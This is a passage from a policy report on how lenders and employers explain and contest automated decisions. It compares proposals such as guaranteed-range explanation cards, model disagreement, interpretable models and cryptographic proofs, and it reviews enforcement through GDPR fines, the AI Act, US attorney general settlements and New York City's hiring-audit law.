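The card also leaves age out of its statements about how long the advice stays valid, even though the tree's limit of 26.5 years means that age affects some of its decisions. A 26-year-old therefore cannot tell whether the advice will still apply after her next birthday.

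The researchers took the limits from the final branch of the tree that contains the suggested values, since the tree gives everyone in a branch the same prediction. This can produce odd results. Their second card is for a model that predicts incomes, and its advice to a part-time worker with a bachelor's degree is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week, but the guarantee lapses if she goes on to a doctorate. She might still get a favourable prediction, because the guarantee covers only one branch and a neighbouring branch can have the same outcome.

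### Why a stated range makes the advice informative

A counterfactual is stable if the model approves everyone whose inputs all fall within a certain range on either side of the suggested values. Günther and colleagues proved that stable advice is also informative about how the model treats other people. Before the applicant reads the card, she can't rule out that the bank's model refuses everyone else in that range, but afterwards she knows that it approves them.

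A guarantee about one input is not enough. If the bank promises only that any balance above $14,000 works for someone of exactly her age and income, the promise covers almost nobody else, and it stops applying to her when she turns a year older.

On the scorecard in the running example, the advice to have $14,000 is not stable. The applicant would score exactly 540, so any drop in her income would mean another refusal. If the bank advised $14,500 instead, she would score 545, and the bank could guarantee approval at any age, provided her income stays above $49,500 and her balance above $14,200.

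The theorem sets no minimum size for the range, so a guarantee that covers one dollar either side would count as informative but would not help anyone who saves for two years. The researchers accept this, but argue that the card at least shows the reader how small the range is.

They also designed a SHAP card for doctors who use a model to predict heart disease. A plot of the SHAP values for age can suggest that older patients have a higher predicted risk. In one example, changing only the patient's age had the opposite effect, because the contributions of other inputs changed too. On the card, two dotted lines show the largest and smallest change in the prediction for the 50 most similar patients. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not read the plot as the effect of age. This card is harder to read than the loan card, and its lines are not a guarantee, since the change for another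 patient could fall outside them.

### Who would verify a card

Günther and colleagues do not name an outside verifier. The provider works out the limits and fills them into a text template, so an applicant would have to trust the organisation that refused her.

A market surveillance authority or data protection authority could check the stated limits. Its examiner could read them directly from a decision tree. For a more complex model, the examiner could generate random applicants within the stated limits and run them through the model. If the model approved 3,000 in a row, the examiner could be about 95% confident that it would refuse fewer than 0.1% of applicants generated this way.

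A bank could also protect itself by stating a very narrow range, unless the law set a minimum width. The law would have to cover cases where the bank replaces its model, because a card describes the model the bank uses now and the sample card has no expiry date. The bank could promise to honour the advice for two years, or to score the second application with the old model.

The researchers think the card fits Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires the instructions for use to cover, where applicable, how the system can help explain its output. The argument works well for the software that fills in the card, because a provider can supply it with the system. A completed card concerns one person, so it belongs with the deployer's duty under Article 86. Günther and colleagues suggest that deployers could build their explanations from the completed card.

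According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, the Consumer Credit Directive applies to consumer loans instead of Article 86. A card could serve the right to an explanation equally well under the directive, but neither law requires a card.

Nobody has yet shown that cards prevent misunderstandings. Günther and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people found counterfactuals easier to understand when these gave ranges, but leave tests of their own cards to future work.

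### Evidence that a refusal was wrong

The card helps an applicant who accepts the refusal and wants to be approved next time. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) starts with an applicant who thinks the bank has made a mistake. She would have repaid the loan all along, whereas recourse is for someone who first has to become likely to repay. Meding and König also worked on explanation cards, so they treat recourse and contesting a decision as complementary aims.

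The researchers distinguish the decision a bank makes from two better ones:

| Decision | The bank approves if | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | She will in fact repay | y = 1 |
| Best possible with the chosen inputs | Her true probability of repaying, given her correct data, is above the bank's threshold | p(x) > τ |
| Actual | The model's estimate, based on the data on file, is above the threshold | p̂(x̃) > τ |

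The actual decision can go wrong because the model's estimate, p̂, differs from the true probability, p, or because the data on file, x̃, differ from the correct data, x. Even the best possible decision can differ from the ideal one if the inputs omit something important.

Ordinary explanations are weak evidence of any of these errors. The researchers searched a German credit dataset for the refused applicant closest to approval. She had asked for 1,344 DM and would have got the loan if she had asked for 38 DM more. If two almost identical applications deserve the same answer, the model must have got one of them wrong. But the mistake could be the approval at 1,382 DM rather than her refusal, so the explanation doesn't give her a claim to a loan.

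An implausible feature attribution is even weaker evidence that a model's decisions are wrong. If LIME suggests that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances, some of the model's estimates for similar applications may be wrong even though all its decisions are right.

The researchers took their extreme example from a decision tree of unlimited depth that judged 68% of test applicants correctly, whereas approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. A careful bank would not use such a model, but the logical point also applies to good models, because they make errors too.

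### Conflicting models, wrong data and neglected facts

Freiesleben and colleagues would give the applicant different evidence. One kind is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the bank trains 100 models on the same data with the same procedure, varying only details such as the random starting point. They are about equally accurate, but 60 refuse her and 40 approve her. If she deserves the loan, 60 are wrong, and if she does not, 40 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her:

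probability of a wrong decision ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

This is a good reason for a loan officer to look at her file. It is a weaker reason to overturn the refusal, because the 40% describes how the bank chooses a model. If she really is a poor risk, the 60 models that refuse her, possibly including the bank's own, are all correct. And if all 100 agree, they may still share a mistake from the training data.

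Evidence of wrong data is much stronger. The bank would show the applicant the figures it used and let her test a limited number of others. She would see that it recorded her income as $50,000, enter $75,000 and get an approval. If she then proved with a payslip that she earns $75,000, the bank could uphold the refusal only by disputing its own model's approval.

She could also submit facts that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that considering more information does not increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision-maker uses it optimally. But the bank's model has no input for the contract, so a person has to judge how much it matters, and the applicant has to persuade that person.

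The researchers think the GDPR arguably gives people access to all three kinds of evidence. Their argument is good for the recorded data, which Article 15 covers, and for new facts, since Article 22 lets people express their point of view. It is weaker for conflicting models, because in Dun & Bradstreet Austria the EU's Court of Justice required an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and the bank did not apply the other 99 models to her application.

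The bank's work is also greatest there, because it would have to train and check many models it never intends to use. Queries could reveal trade secrets, and staff would have to read whatever applicants send in. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest means little without this evidence, and that a bank unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. They assume, however, that the bank wants to find its mistakes. They leave open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate when a bank would rather defend its refusals.

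### Letting the applicant ask the questions

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard for evidence, which only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. Disagreement between models would meet this standard more easily than it would meet a standard for requiring the bank to reverse its decision.

They also defend using counterfactuals to challenge discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues exclude from their analysis. If a job applicant learns that she would have got an interview had she been white, she has grounds for a complaint whether or not she was the best candidate. But a company that offers recourse has no reason to send her this counterfactual, since she cannot change her race.

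Checking for discrimination can take many counterfactuals. A model that rejects a Black woman might still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, yet accept a white man with the same record. Covering every combination of three suspect characteristics takes seven counterfactuals, and covering five takes 31. If race is not an input, the applicant cannot test its effect directly, although the model may use her postcode as a substitute.

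Errors in the data are easier to deal with. Like Freiesleben and colleagues, Huang and Grote would show the applicant the data on file.

For other errors, they would let applicants ask the model a limited number of their own questions, so the company could no longer pick the counterfactual that suits it best. The limit is necessary because someone with enough answers could rebuild the model or infer private information from it.

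Applicants may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom employers turned down for low-skilled jobs after personality tests. He might not have realised that his condition had affected his test results. Huang and Grote propose case workers with legal and statistical knowledge who help people choose their questions. This would be expensive, and they don't say how much cost is acceptable. A case worker employed by the bank would also have divided loyalties, so an independent advice service might do the job better.

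### Requiring interpretable models

All these proposals try to compensate for models that people cannot interpret. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should instead use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She rejected the common assumption that an interpretable model has to be less accurate.

Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) make the same argument to policymakers in *Explainable AI Policy*, published by a Canadian think tank. They object that a post-hoc explanation only approximates the model and so can hide bias. In lending, policing and health care, they would allow such explanations only as a last resort, if at all. They are less concerned about online advertising or web search.

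All three work for PolyML, which develops its own technique for explainable models. They promote choosing the most important inputs before building a model, which they say makes any model fully interpretable. But someone who knows which inputs a model uses may still not know how it combines them. The deep decision tree in the previous section used only age, income and balance, and it still refused people who had saved more than the bank had advised.

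Their general argument doesn't depend on this technique. For lending, the main question is how much accuracy lenders would lose by using an interpretable model. In the German credit example, Freiesleben and colleagues also trained a tree at most three levels deep. It classified 73% of test applicants correctly, five percentage points more than the deep tree. This shows that added complexity can make a model worse, but the dataset covers only 1,000 people and the researchers did not try to build the best complex model.

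*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* cites research in which banks tended to choose simpler models that were accurate enough. A law requiring readable models would therefore place little burden on such banks. But they wanted readable models mainly so that their own specialists could improve them. A bank could comply with the law and still send an applicant a letter she could not understand, so a separate rule would be needed to require understandable letters.

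It would also need to define "interpretable". A formula that multiplies each input by a weight is interpretable in principle, but nobody can keep 300 weights in mind. Legislators could limit the number of inputs or rules, which an inspector can count. They could allow an exception if a bank showed, using its own past loans, that every model within the limit was clearly less accurate.

### Justifying the decision

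Even a readable model may not show why a bank is entitled to use a particular factor. Łukasz Górski's *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* therefore calls for "justifiable AI". A judge has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, but is not expected to describe the brain activity behind the judgment. A judge who relies on an expert witness cannot simply write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank should not be able to justify a decision just by citing a score either.

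In the running example, the bank would state the applicant's recorded income and balance and the lending policy that led to the refusal. It would also explain why the law allows it to use these figures. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, a creditor must assess applicants on relevant and accurate financial information that is necessary and proportionate. If the model had also scored her on the shops she uses, the bank would have to justify that choice. A fidelity test could confirm that the model used this information, but not that using it was lawful.

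Górski finds support in the directive's wording, which entitles consumers to be told about the significance and effects of the automated processing as well as its logic. This is a broad reading, and Górski cites no court ruling that confirms it for the directive.

A convincing argument may not describe how the model reached its decision, which is also a problem with the ISO/IEC draft's definition of a justification. The law would therefore have to require the bank to justify the factors that the model used, which are hard to find for a complex model. Górski suggests that a language model could write the justifications, with a layer of fixed rules to keep it accurate, but has not yet built such a system.

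### Allowing opaque models with safeguards

Supporters of opaque models point out that people rarely get a full account of how a human official reached a decision, so they see a stricter standard for algorithms as a double standard. Huang and Grote also report the criticism that most people lack the statistical knowledge to interpret algorithmic explanations. Some critics therefore want independent institutions to establish that a model is safe, much as regulators do for medicines. A patient can reasonably take a drug without knowing how it works if trials have shown that it is effective.

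Accuracy also matters to applicants. Suppose a complex model identifies 200 more people in every 10,000 who would repay, without approving any more who would default. If the law banned that model, those 200 people would be denied loans so that others could get clearer letters. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, in a 2025 Bank for International Settlements paper, likewise suggest that supervisors could accept less explainable models that perform better, provided banks manage the risks.

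As a safeguard, *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) proposes tracking the share of decisions whose explanations fall below a set quality. In a fraud detection system that handled 50,000 transactions a day, the share was 23% overall but 62% in the riskiest category. Breaking down the figures is sensible because an average can hide problems in the decisions that matter most. The quality measure is less convincing because it partly depends on whether two explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, agree, and agreement does not show that either is right.

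The comparison with medicines applies to the decision whether to use a model, but it does not help an applicant who thinks the bank has her income wrong. Even if a model is right about 95% of people, she may be among the other 5%, and no test of its general accuracy would reveal that. A bank that adopts such safeguards must still meet its existing duties to explain refusals.

### Proving which model produced the explanation

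A bank could also use cryptography to prove that an explanation came from its model while keeping the model secret. It would publish a commitment, a short code that ties the bank to one model without revealing it. With each refusal, it would send a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was correct without disclosing the secret numbers in it. The applicant's software could then confirm that the committed model gave her 440 points and that the explanation follows from that model by the stated method.

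The bank could no longer explain one model while using another, provided all applicants can see that they have the same code. If the explanation method draws random samples, as LIME does, the rules would also have to fix the random numbers in advance. Otherwise the bank could repeat the calculation until it got a result it liked.

Checking a proof is quick, but producing one takes far more computing than the original calculation. The amount of computing depends on how often the explanation method calls the model. A counterfactual needs only two calls, one for the refusal and one for the approval, whereas SHAP and LIME may need hundreds or thousands. Researchers have built prototypes for small neural networks and similar models.

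The proof covers only the calculation. If the bank has recorded the wrong income, it can still produce a valid proof that $50,000 leads to a refusal. A proof also does not show that the bank chose a helpful explanation or that the model is fair. An authority that can rerun the stored model gets much the same assurance more easily, so proofs would be most useful where no trusted outsider has access to the model.

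### What the proposals demand

| Proposal | What the bank must do | What an inspector could check | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation card | State the range in which its advice holds | Whether the model approves people within that range | Sample cards from public datasets, not yet tested on readers |
| Conflicting models | Train many equally good models and report how they split | Whether the models are comparable and the count is correct | A theorem |
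| Recorded data and queries | Show the data on file and answer a few "what if" questions | Whether the data and answers match the stored records and model | Access to data is already law in the EU; wider queries are a proposal |
| New facts | Have a person consider them | Whether the file shows a real review | Overlaps with existing rights to human review |
| Interpretable model | Keep the model within a set size | The model itself | Already common in banks |
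| Justification | Link the actual reasons to its policy and the law | Whether the law allows each factor and the model used it | No system built |
| Opaque model with safeguards | Test and monitor the model | Test results and monitoring records | Builds on existing supervision of bank models |
| Cryptographic proof | Publish a commitment and compute a proof for each letter | The proof, without seeing the model | Prototypes for small models |

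Showing applicants their recorded data should come first. It is cheap, it works for every type of model, and an inspector can compare it with the bank's files. It is also the only measure in the table that reliably reveals an incorrectly recorded income.

Several of the other proposals are easier to carry out if the model is interpretable. A bank with a scorecard can calculate the range for an explanation card in minutes, whereas a bank with a complex model may be unable to guarantee one. Instead of banning complex models, legislators could require every lender to guarantee its advice over a minimum range and let the lender choose its model. Lenders that chose complex models would then be responsible for resolving any difficulty in giving the guarantee.

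## How explanation duties are enforced

If a bank ignores an applicant's request for an explanation or sends her false reasons, data protection authorities, market surveillance authorities, financial supervisors, state attorneys general and courts can all find out and act. They differ in who can start a case, what evidence they can demand and what they can order.

### Data protection authorities

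An applicant in the EU can complain free of charge to a data protection authority, which can also open a case on its own initiative. The authority can demand the information it needs from the company, enter the company's premises, order it to answer the applicant's request and fine it. The maximum fine for ignoring the GDPR right to an explanation is €20 million or 4% of yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

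In May 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, identifies the bank as Deutsche Kreditbank. The bank's software had rejected a customer's credit card application despite the customer's high income and good credit history. When the customer asked why, the bank sent only generic information about its scoring process, according to *Privacy in the Banking Sector* (2023), an article by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal. The authority fined the bank for withholding comprehensible reasons (BlnBDI's press release *Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit veröffentlicht Jahresbericht 2023* (2024)), not for refusing the card.

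HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) reports a similar case from 2025, in which the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000. The company's software had refused credit cards to several customers despite their good credit standing, and the company gave inadequate answers when they asked for reasons. The authority had already reduced this amount considerably because the company cooperated and worked hard to improve its process. The company accepted the fine.

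Such fines are rare. The Berlin case accounted for more than half of the total value of the fines that the city's authority, BlnBDI, imposed in 2023. That year it received 5,537 complaints and requests for advice, and issued 139 reprimands and two orders. A customer who still wants an explanation after a fine also needs the authority to order the company to provide one.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French authority CNIL, the case began with a complaint CNIL received in 2020 from the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation acting for 171 French drivers. The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

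According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, it deactivated the accounts permanently. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were blocked. The Dutch authority found that Uber had made prohibited automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has since stopped both violations but has appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

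Uber disputes some of the facts. As Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions, so it understates how many drivers the case concerns. Uber's claim about permanent deactivations matters more, because if Uber can prove that a person properly examined each one, those decisions were not solely automated.

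The authority set the fine as a share of Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that the fine was 1.85% of that turnover, below the legal maximum of 4%. The published summary does not divide the fine between the automated decisions and the missing information. The information breach also concerned Article 13 of the GDPR, which requires companies to tell people about automated decisions when collecting their data. The authority did not penalise Uber for giving an individual driver the wrong reasons.

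The same complaint had already led to two other fines against Uber. CNIL lists a €10 million fine in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and a €290 million fine in July 2024 for sending their data outside the EU. The €10 million fine concerned matters such as how long Uber kept the data, not the reasons for its decisions.

### Market surveillance under the AI Act

The AI Act is enforced mainly after a system is in use. Of the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones currently involve an outside assessor, as the European Parliament and Council confirm in the preamble to the 2026 amendments. Providers of credit-scoring, recruitment and other listed systems assess their own systems.

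Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to believe someone has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, a copy of the amended text, shows that the authority must take complaints into account and handle them under its own procedures. The article does not entitle the complainant to a decision. When the Hesse data protection authority rejected the complaint of OQ, the woman in the SCHUFA case, she could take it to court, but Article 85 itself provides no such appeal.

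*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes that consumers first request an explanation under Article 86, then complain under Article 85 if the explanation suggests that the company broke the law. A company that thought it owed no explanation would have to say why within a short deadline. BEUC warns that without clear guidelines the right could become purely formal. The procedure would work well when a company stays silent but less well when it lies, because the consumer would be relying on the company's own explanation to discover the breach.

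The authority has access to much better evidence than the applicant. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, providers must give it full access to their documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system. General EU rules on product inspection, which also cover AI systems, let it inspect premises unannounced and obtain samples under a cover identity. It can use these powers remotely, so an inspector might be able to submit invented loan applications online and study the replies.

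Source code is harder to get. The authority must have exhausted other tests or found them insufficient, and it must need the code to assess the technical requirements for high-risk systems, such as transparency towards deployers. The applicant's right under Article 86 is not one of those requirements, so a false letter to her would not by itself justify a request for the code. This may matter little in practice, because an inspector can rerun a decision without reading the code.

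If the authority finds a breach, it can order the company to correct the system or withdraw it from the market. Article 99 sets the maximum fines, and companies other than small and mid-sized ones face whichever figure is higher:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using a prohibited AI practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover |
| Breaking a listed duty, including most duties of providers and deployers | €15 million or 3% |
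| Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request | €7.5 million or 1% |

The list of duties in the middle row does not include Article 86. A software company that sells the bank an opaque scoring system risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover, as does a bank that fails to tell the applicant it used a high-risk system. But the Act sets no fine of its own for a bank that tells the applicant about the system and then refuses to explain the decision. Article 99(1) requires member states to set penalties for every infringement, so the amount depends on national law. These penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", which leaves room for large differences between countries.

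The 2026 amendments created an exception for companies that the EU's AI Office supervises directly, including those whose AI systems run on their own general-purpose models. The Office can fine these companies for breaking any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". If such a company used its own system to reject job applicants and then refused to explain why, it could face the fine of €15 million or 3%. National authorities still supervise systems that banks provide for their financial services, so a mortgage applicant has to rely on national penalties.

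The European Commission's *Article 86* page confirms that other EU laws take priority over Article 86, so the penalty also depends on which law gives the applicant her right to an explanation. If software alone refuses her a mortgage, the GDPR applies, and a bank that doesn't explain the refusal risks a fine of up to 4% of turnover. If a loan officer relies partly on a score to refuse her, the bank may face only whatever penalty national law provides.

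### Financial supervisors

A bank's financial supervisor is normally also the market surveillance authority for the bank's AI systems that are directly connected with financial services. A member state may choose a different authority if it ensures coordination.

A financial supervisor can check explanations without waiting for a complaint. It already examines banks regularly, can ask for a sample of refusal letters during a routine visit, and has specialists who understand credit models. But supervisors are used to looking for risks to the bank, and a misleading letter to a refused applicant poses very little risk to its finances. A supervisor that inspects only the model's accuracy could approve a system whose letters are wrong.

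In the United States, federal examiners can check a bank's adverse action notices against its files and order it to correct them. The CFPB's retreat from enforcement since 2025 has made that less likely, at least for the lenders it supervises.

### State attorneys general

State attorneys general can fill part of this gap. On 10 July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a settlement with Earnest, a company that makes and refinances student loans (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The attorney general had investigated Earnest under the state's consumer protection law.

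When Earnest's software left employees to enter the reasons for a refusal, they had to pick one to three from a drop-down menu, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Versions of the menu left out educational factors that the scoring models used, such as the ranking of the applicant's school. When the real reason was missing, employees chose another. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the scoring model had refused the applicant, but could not see how it had reached its result.

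The attorney general also objected to the decisions themselves. Until September 2017, a scoring model for refinancing used the average default rate at the applicant's school, which made it more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card. The company had not tested its models for such unequal effects.

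Earnest denied the allegations and settled without admitting a violation, so no court has decided whether they were true. It agreed to pay $2.5 million, which the attorney general may distribute to consumers or use for other purposes. The settlement doesn't divide the money between the discrimination claims and the claims about inaccurate notices.

The other terms set out in more detail how Earnest must prevent false reasons. It must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for lending, and must be able to validate every reason on every notice. It must document each decision and keep the documents for four years. It must report to the attorney general every year for three years after its initial report, and hand over raw data about Massachusetts customers on request. The attorney general must notify Earnest and give it ten days to respond before going to court over a breach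 of these terms.

Colorado's attorney general will enforce the state's new law on automated decisions from January 2027. According to the official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a violation counts as a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. Civil penalties under that act run up to $20,000 per violation, and each affected consumer can count as a separate violation. A bank that failed to send 1,000 notices could in theory owe $20 million.

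Until 2030, however, the attorney general must give the company 60 days' notice and a chance to correct the violation, if it can be corrected. A bank could therefore skip its notices, wait for a warning and then send them without paying a penalty. This is reasonable while companies learn the rules, but it gives them little reason to check in advance whether their explanations are accurate. It also doesn't help an applicant who needed the information months earlier to correct her file.

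The law gives applicants no new right to sue, but it sets out how developers and deployers share fault if someone sues for discrimination under existing law.

### Private and collective claims

An American applicant can sue a lender herself under ECOA, the federal law that requires adverse action notices. She has five years to sue, and the court can order the lender to produce documents and its staff to testify. She can recover her actual losses, her lawyer's fees and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. In a class action, total punitive damages are capped at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is lower. Actual losses are difficult to prove because the applicant must show what she would have done differently had she received the true reasons.

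In the EU, people can sue for compensation if a breach of the GDPR has harmed them. The Swiss group PersonalData.io, which helped the French drivers obtain their data from Uber, is preparing a class action for them, Sterling reports. A driver, who can calculate the income lost during a deactivation, can show harm much more easily than an applicant whose only complaint is a vague letter.

Consumer organisations can also bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act. The provision allowing this has applied since 27 July 2026, but it will have little effect on credit scoring until the main duties start in December 2027. An organisation can ask a court to stop a practice or award compensation. Once it has presented the evidence reasonably available to it, it can ask the court to order the company to disclose more evidence.

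The EU's new Product Liability Directive has similar rules on evidence for people injured by defective products. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, notes that claimants have the right to request disclosure of evidence.

Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong dose and injures a patient. She must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court must protect trade secrets, but the manufacturer cannot withhold evidence merely because it contains them. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect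 if the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that one is likely.

A refused loan does not qualify, so the applicant cannot use the EU's strongest rules for obtaining evidence from AI companies. The directive compensates people for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for purely financial losses or discrimination. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped claimants obtain evidence in other cases, including some discrimination claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

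### What the penalties were for

| Case | Amount | For the decision | For the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin bank, 2023 | €300,000 | None | Withholding comprehensible reasons |
| Hamburg financial company, 2025 | €492,000 | None | Inadequate answers to customers |
| Earnest, 2025 | $2.5 million settlement, allegations denied | Alleged discrimination and untested models | Allegedly inaccurate and vague reasons; share unknown |
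| Uber, 2026 | €824,990,000, under appeal | Automated deactivation | Too little information about automated decisions; share unknown |

The two fines purely for failing to explain total €792,000, less than a thousandth of the Uber fine. GDPR fines take account of a company's size and the seriousness of the breach, so the gap doesn't measure how important authorities consider explanations. But it does make the Uber fine poor evidence of what a bank risks by sending an unhelpful letter.

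The routes also suit different problems:

| Route | Who starts it | Evidence it can compel | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | The applicant, an organisation acting for her, or the authority | Information from the company and access to its premises | An answer to the applicant, an end to the practice, a fine |
| Market surveillance, including financial supervisors | The authority, with or without a complaint | Technical file, data sets and sometimes source code | Correction or withdrawal of the system, a fine |
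| State attorney general | The attorney general | Company documents and testimony | Penalties; new procedures and monitoring under a settlement or court order |
| Private or collective claim | The applicant or a group | Documents that a court orders the company to disclose | Compensation and sometimes an end to the practice |

Complaining to the data protection authority is the simplest route for an applicant in the EU who has received no reasons for an automated decision. If thousands of decision letters may contain the wrong reason, a market surveillance authority or state attorney general is better placed to examine the system that produces them.

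### Missing reasons are easier to prove than false ones

The Berlin and Hamburg authorities could establish the breaches largely by comparing customers' questions with the companies' replies. After the Berlin fine, the head of that authority, Meike Kamp, said that companies must justify automated decisions "in a valid and comprehensible manner", according to IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision making*. An official can judge from the letter alone whether an explanation is comprehensible, but not whether it is valid. If the Berlin bank had written that the customer had made too many recent credit applications, the letter would have looked adequate, and the authority would have needed the customer's data and the bank's model to find out whether the explanation was true.

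Complaints make this imbalance worse. Suppose a bank sends 10,000 refusals, of which 200 give no reasons and 500 give plausible but false reasons. If one in ten of the people given no reasons complains, the authority receives 20 complaints. It may receive none about the false reasons, because those applicants have no cause for suspicion. An authority that relies on complaints would then correct the missing reasons but overlook the false ones, which are more common.

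The Earnest investigation shows that an attorney general can find faults in explanations without establishing the true reason for every refusal. If a school's ranking could lower an applicant's score but was missing from the menu of reasons, employees could not select it, however important it had been. Investigators could find that omission by comparing the menu with the model's inputs.

Inspectors could look for other clear errors in the same way:

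- If the letter names income, the inspector reruns the application with many different incomes. If the score never changes, income was not a reason for this refusal.
- If a fixed rule refused the applicant automatically, the inspector checks that the letter names that rule and not a low-scoring input.
- If the letter contains a figure, such as a recorded income of $50,000, it must match the figure that the model received.

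These checks would catch a bank that invents reasons or picks the closest option on a form, but they would not show which of two genuine factors was the main reason for a complex model's decision.

### Records, samples and the burden of proof

Earnest must keep the inputs and the model's prediction for each application, along with a list of each model's parameters and the dates it was in use. The attorney general should be able to recalculate an old score from these records.

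The usual retention periods are shorter. Regulation B generally requires American lenders to keep records of a consumer credit application for 25 months, even though the applicant can sue for five years. Colorado will require companies to keep records that demonstrate compliance for at least three years. The AI Act requires most deployers to keep a system's logs for at least six months, though banks follow the record-keeping rules of financial law instead. Six months would be too short for a dispute like CK's, which has lasted years.

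Keeping more records also puts applicants' privacy at risk, because the bank would hold sensitive data about people it refused. A reasonable rule would let only staff who handle disputes and audits see the records, and would require the bank to delete them once the applicant can no longer bring a claim.

With these records, an authority can find a widespread problem without checking every letter. If a share p of the letters is false and the inspector tests n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false letter is:

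1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the letters are false, testing 59 gives the inspector about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% are false, the inspector must test 299 for the same chance. These figures assume that the test detects every false letter checked, which is realistic for the clear errors above but not for disputes about the main reason. The authority should choose the letters itself from all refusals, because people who complain are not a typical sample.

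A bank can defeat such a test by deleting the inputs or replacing the model. The law could discourage this by shifting the burden of proof. If the bank could not reproduce a decision from its records, the authority would presume that the explanation was inaccurate, and the bank would have to send a new one and reconsider the application. The Product Liability Directive has a similar presumption against manufacturers that fail to disclose evidence, and the GDPR already makes a company responsible for demonstrating that it processes personal data transparently.

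Banks could object that they would be penalised for losing a file even if the letter had been true. The presumption should therefore be rebuttable, and a single lost file should lead to a new letter, not a fine. The presumption should not extend to whether the applicant deserved the loan, because a false reason does not prove that she would repay. A bank with a complex model would need a realistic way to rebut the presumption, such as showing that it applied its recorded method correctly and that the letter passed the checks for clear errors.

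An authority could also use the AI Act's rule against misleading authorities. It could send a bank a sample of the bank's letters to applicants and ask it to confirm, with supporting records, that each letter names factors the model used. If the bank confirmed a false letter, it would risk a fine of €7.5 million or 1% of its turnover for misleading the authority, even in a country where national law sets only a small penalty for misleading the applicant.

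## What existing disclosure duties have achieved

Several disclosure duties have been in force long enough for researchers to check how organisations responded. A duty may achieve little because it is so badly drafted that an organisation can comply without revealing anything useful, or because organisations break a clear rule and nobody stops them. In other cases, an organisation provides the required explanation but the reader can't use it. These problems need different remedies, since a larger fine won't fix a badly drafted rule.

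### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for race and sex bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool, but they don't have to explain individual rejections.

The audits report an impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share it selects from the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

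In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested whether job seekers could find these documents. In October and November 2023, 155 trained students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers had picked the employers at random from a list mostly of companies that had hired recent Cornell University graduates, so the results may not hold for lower-paid work. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

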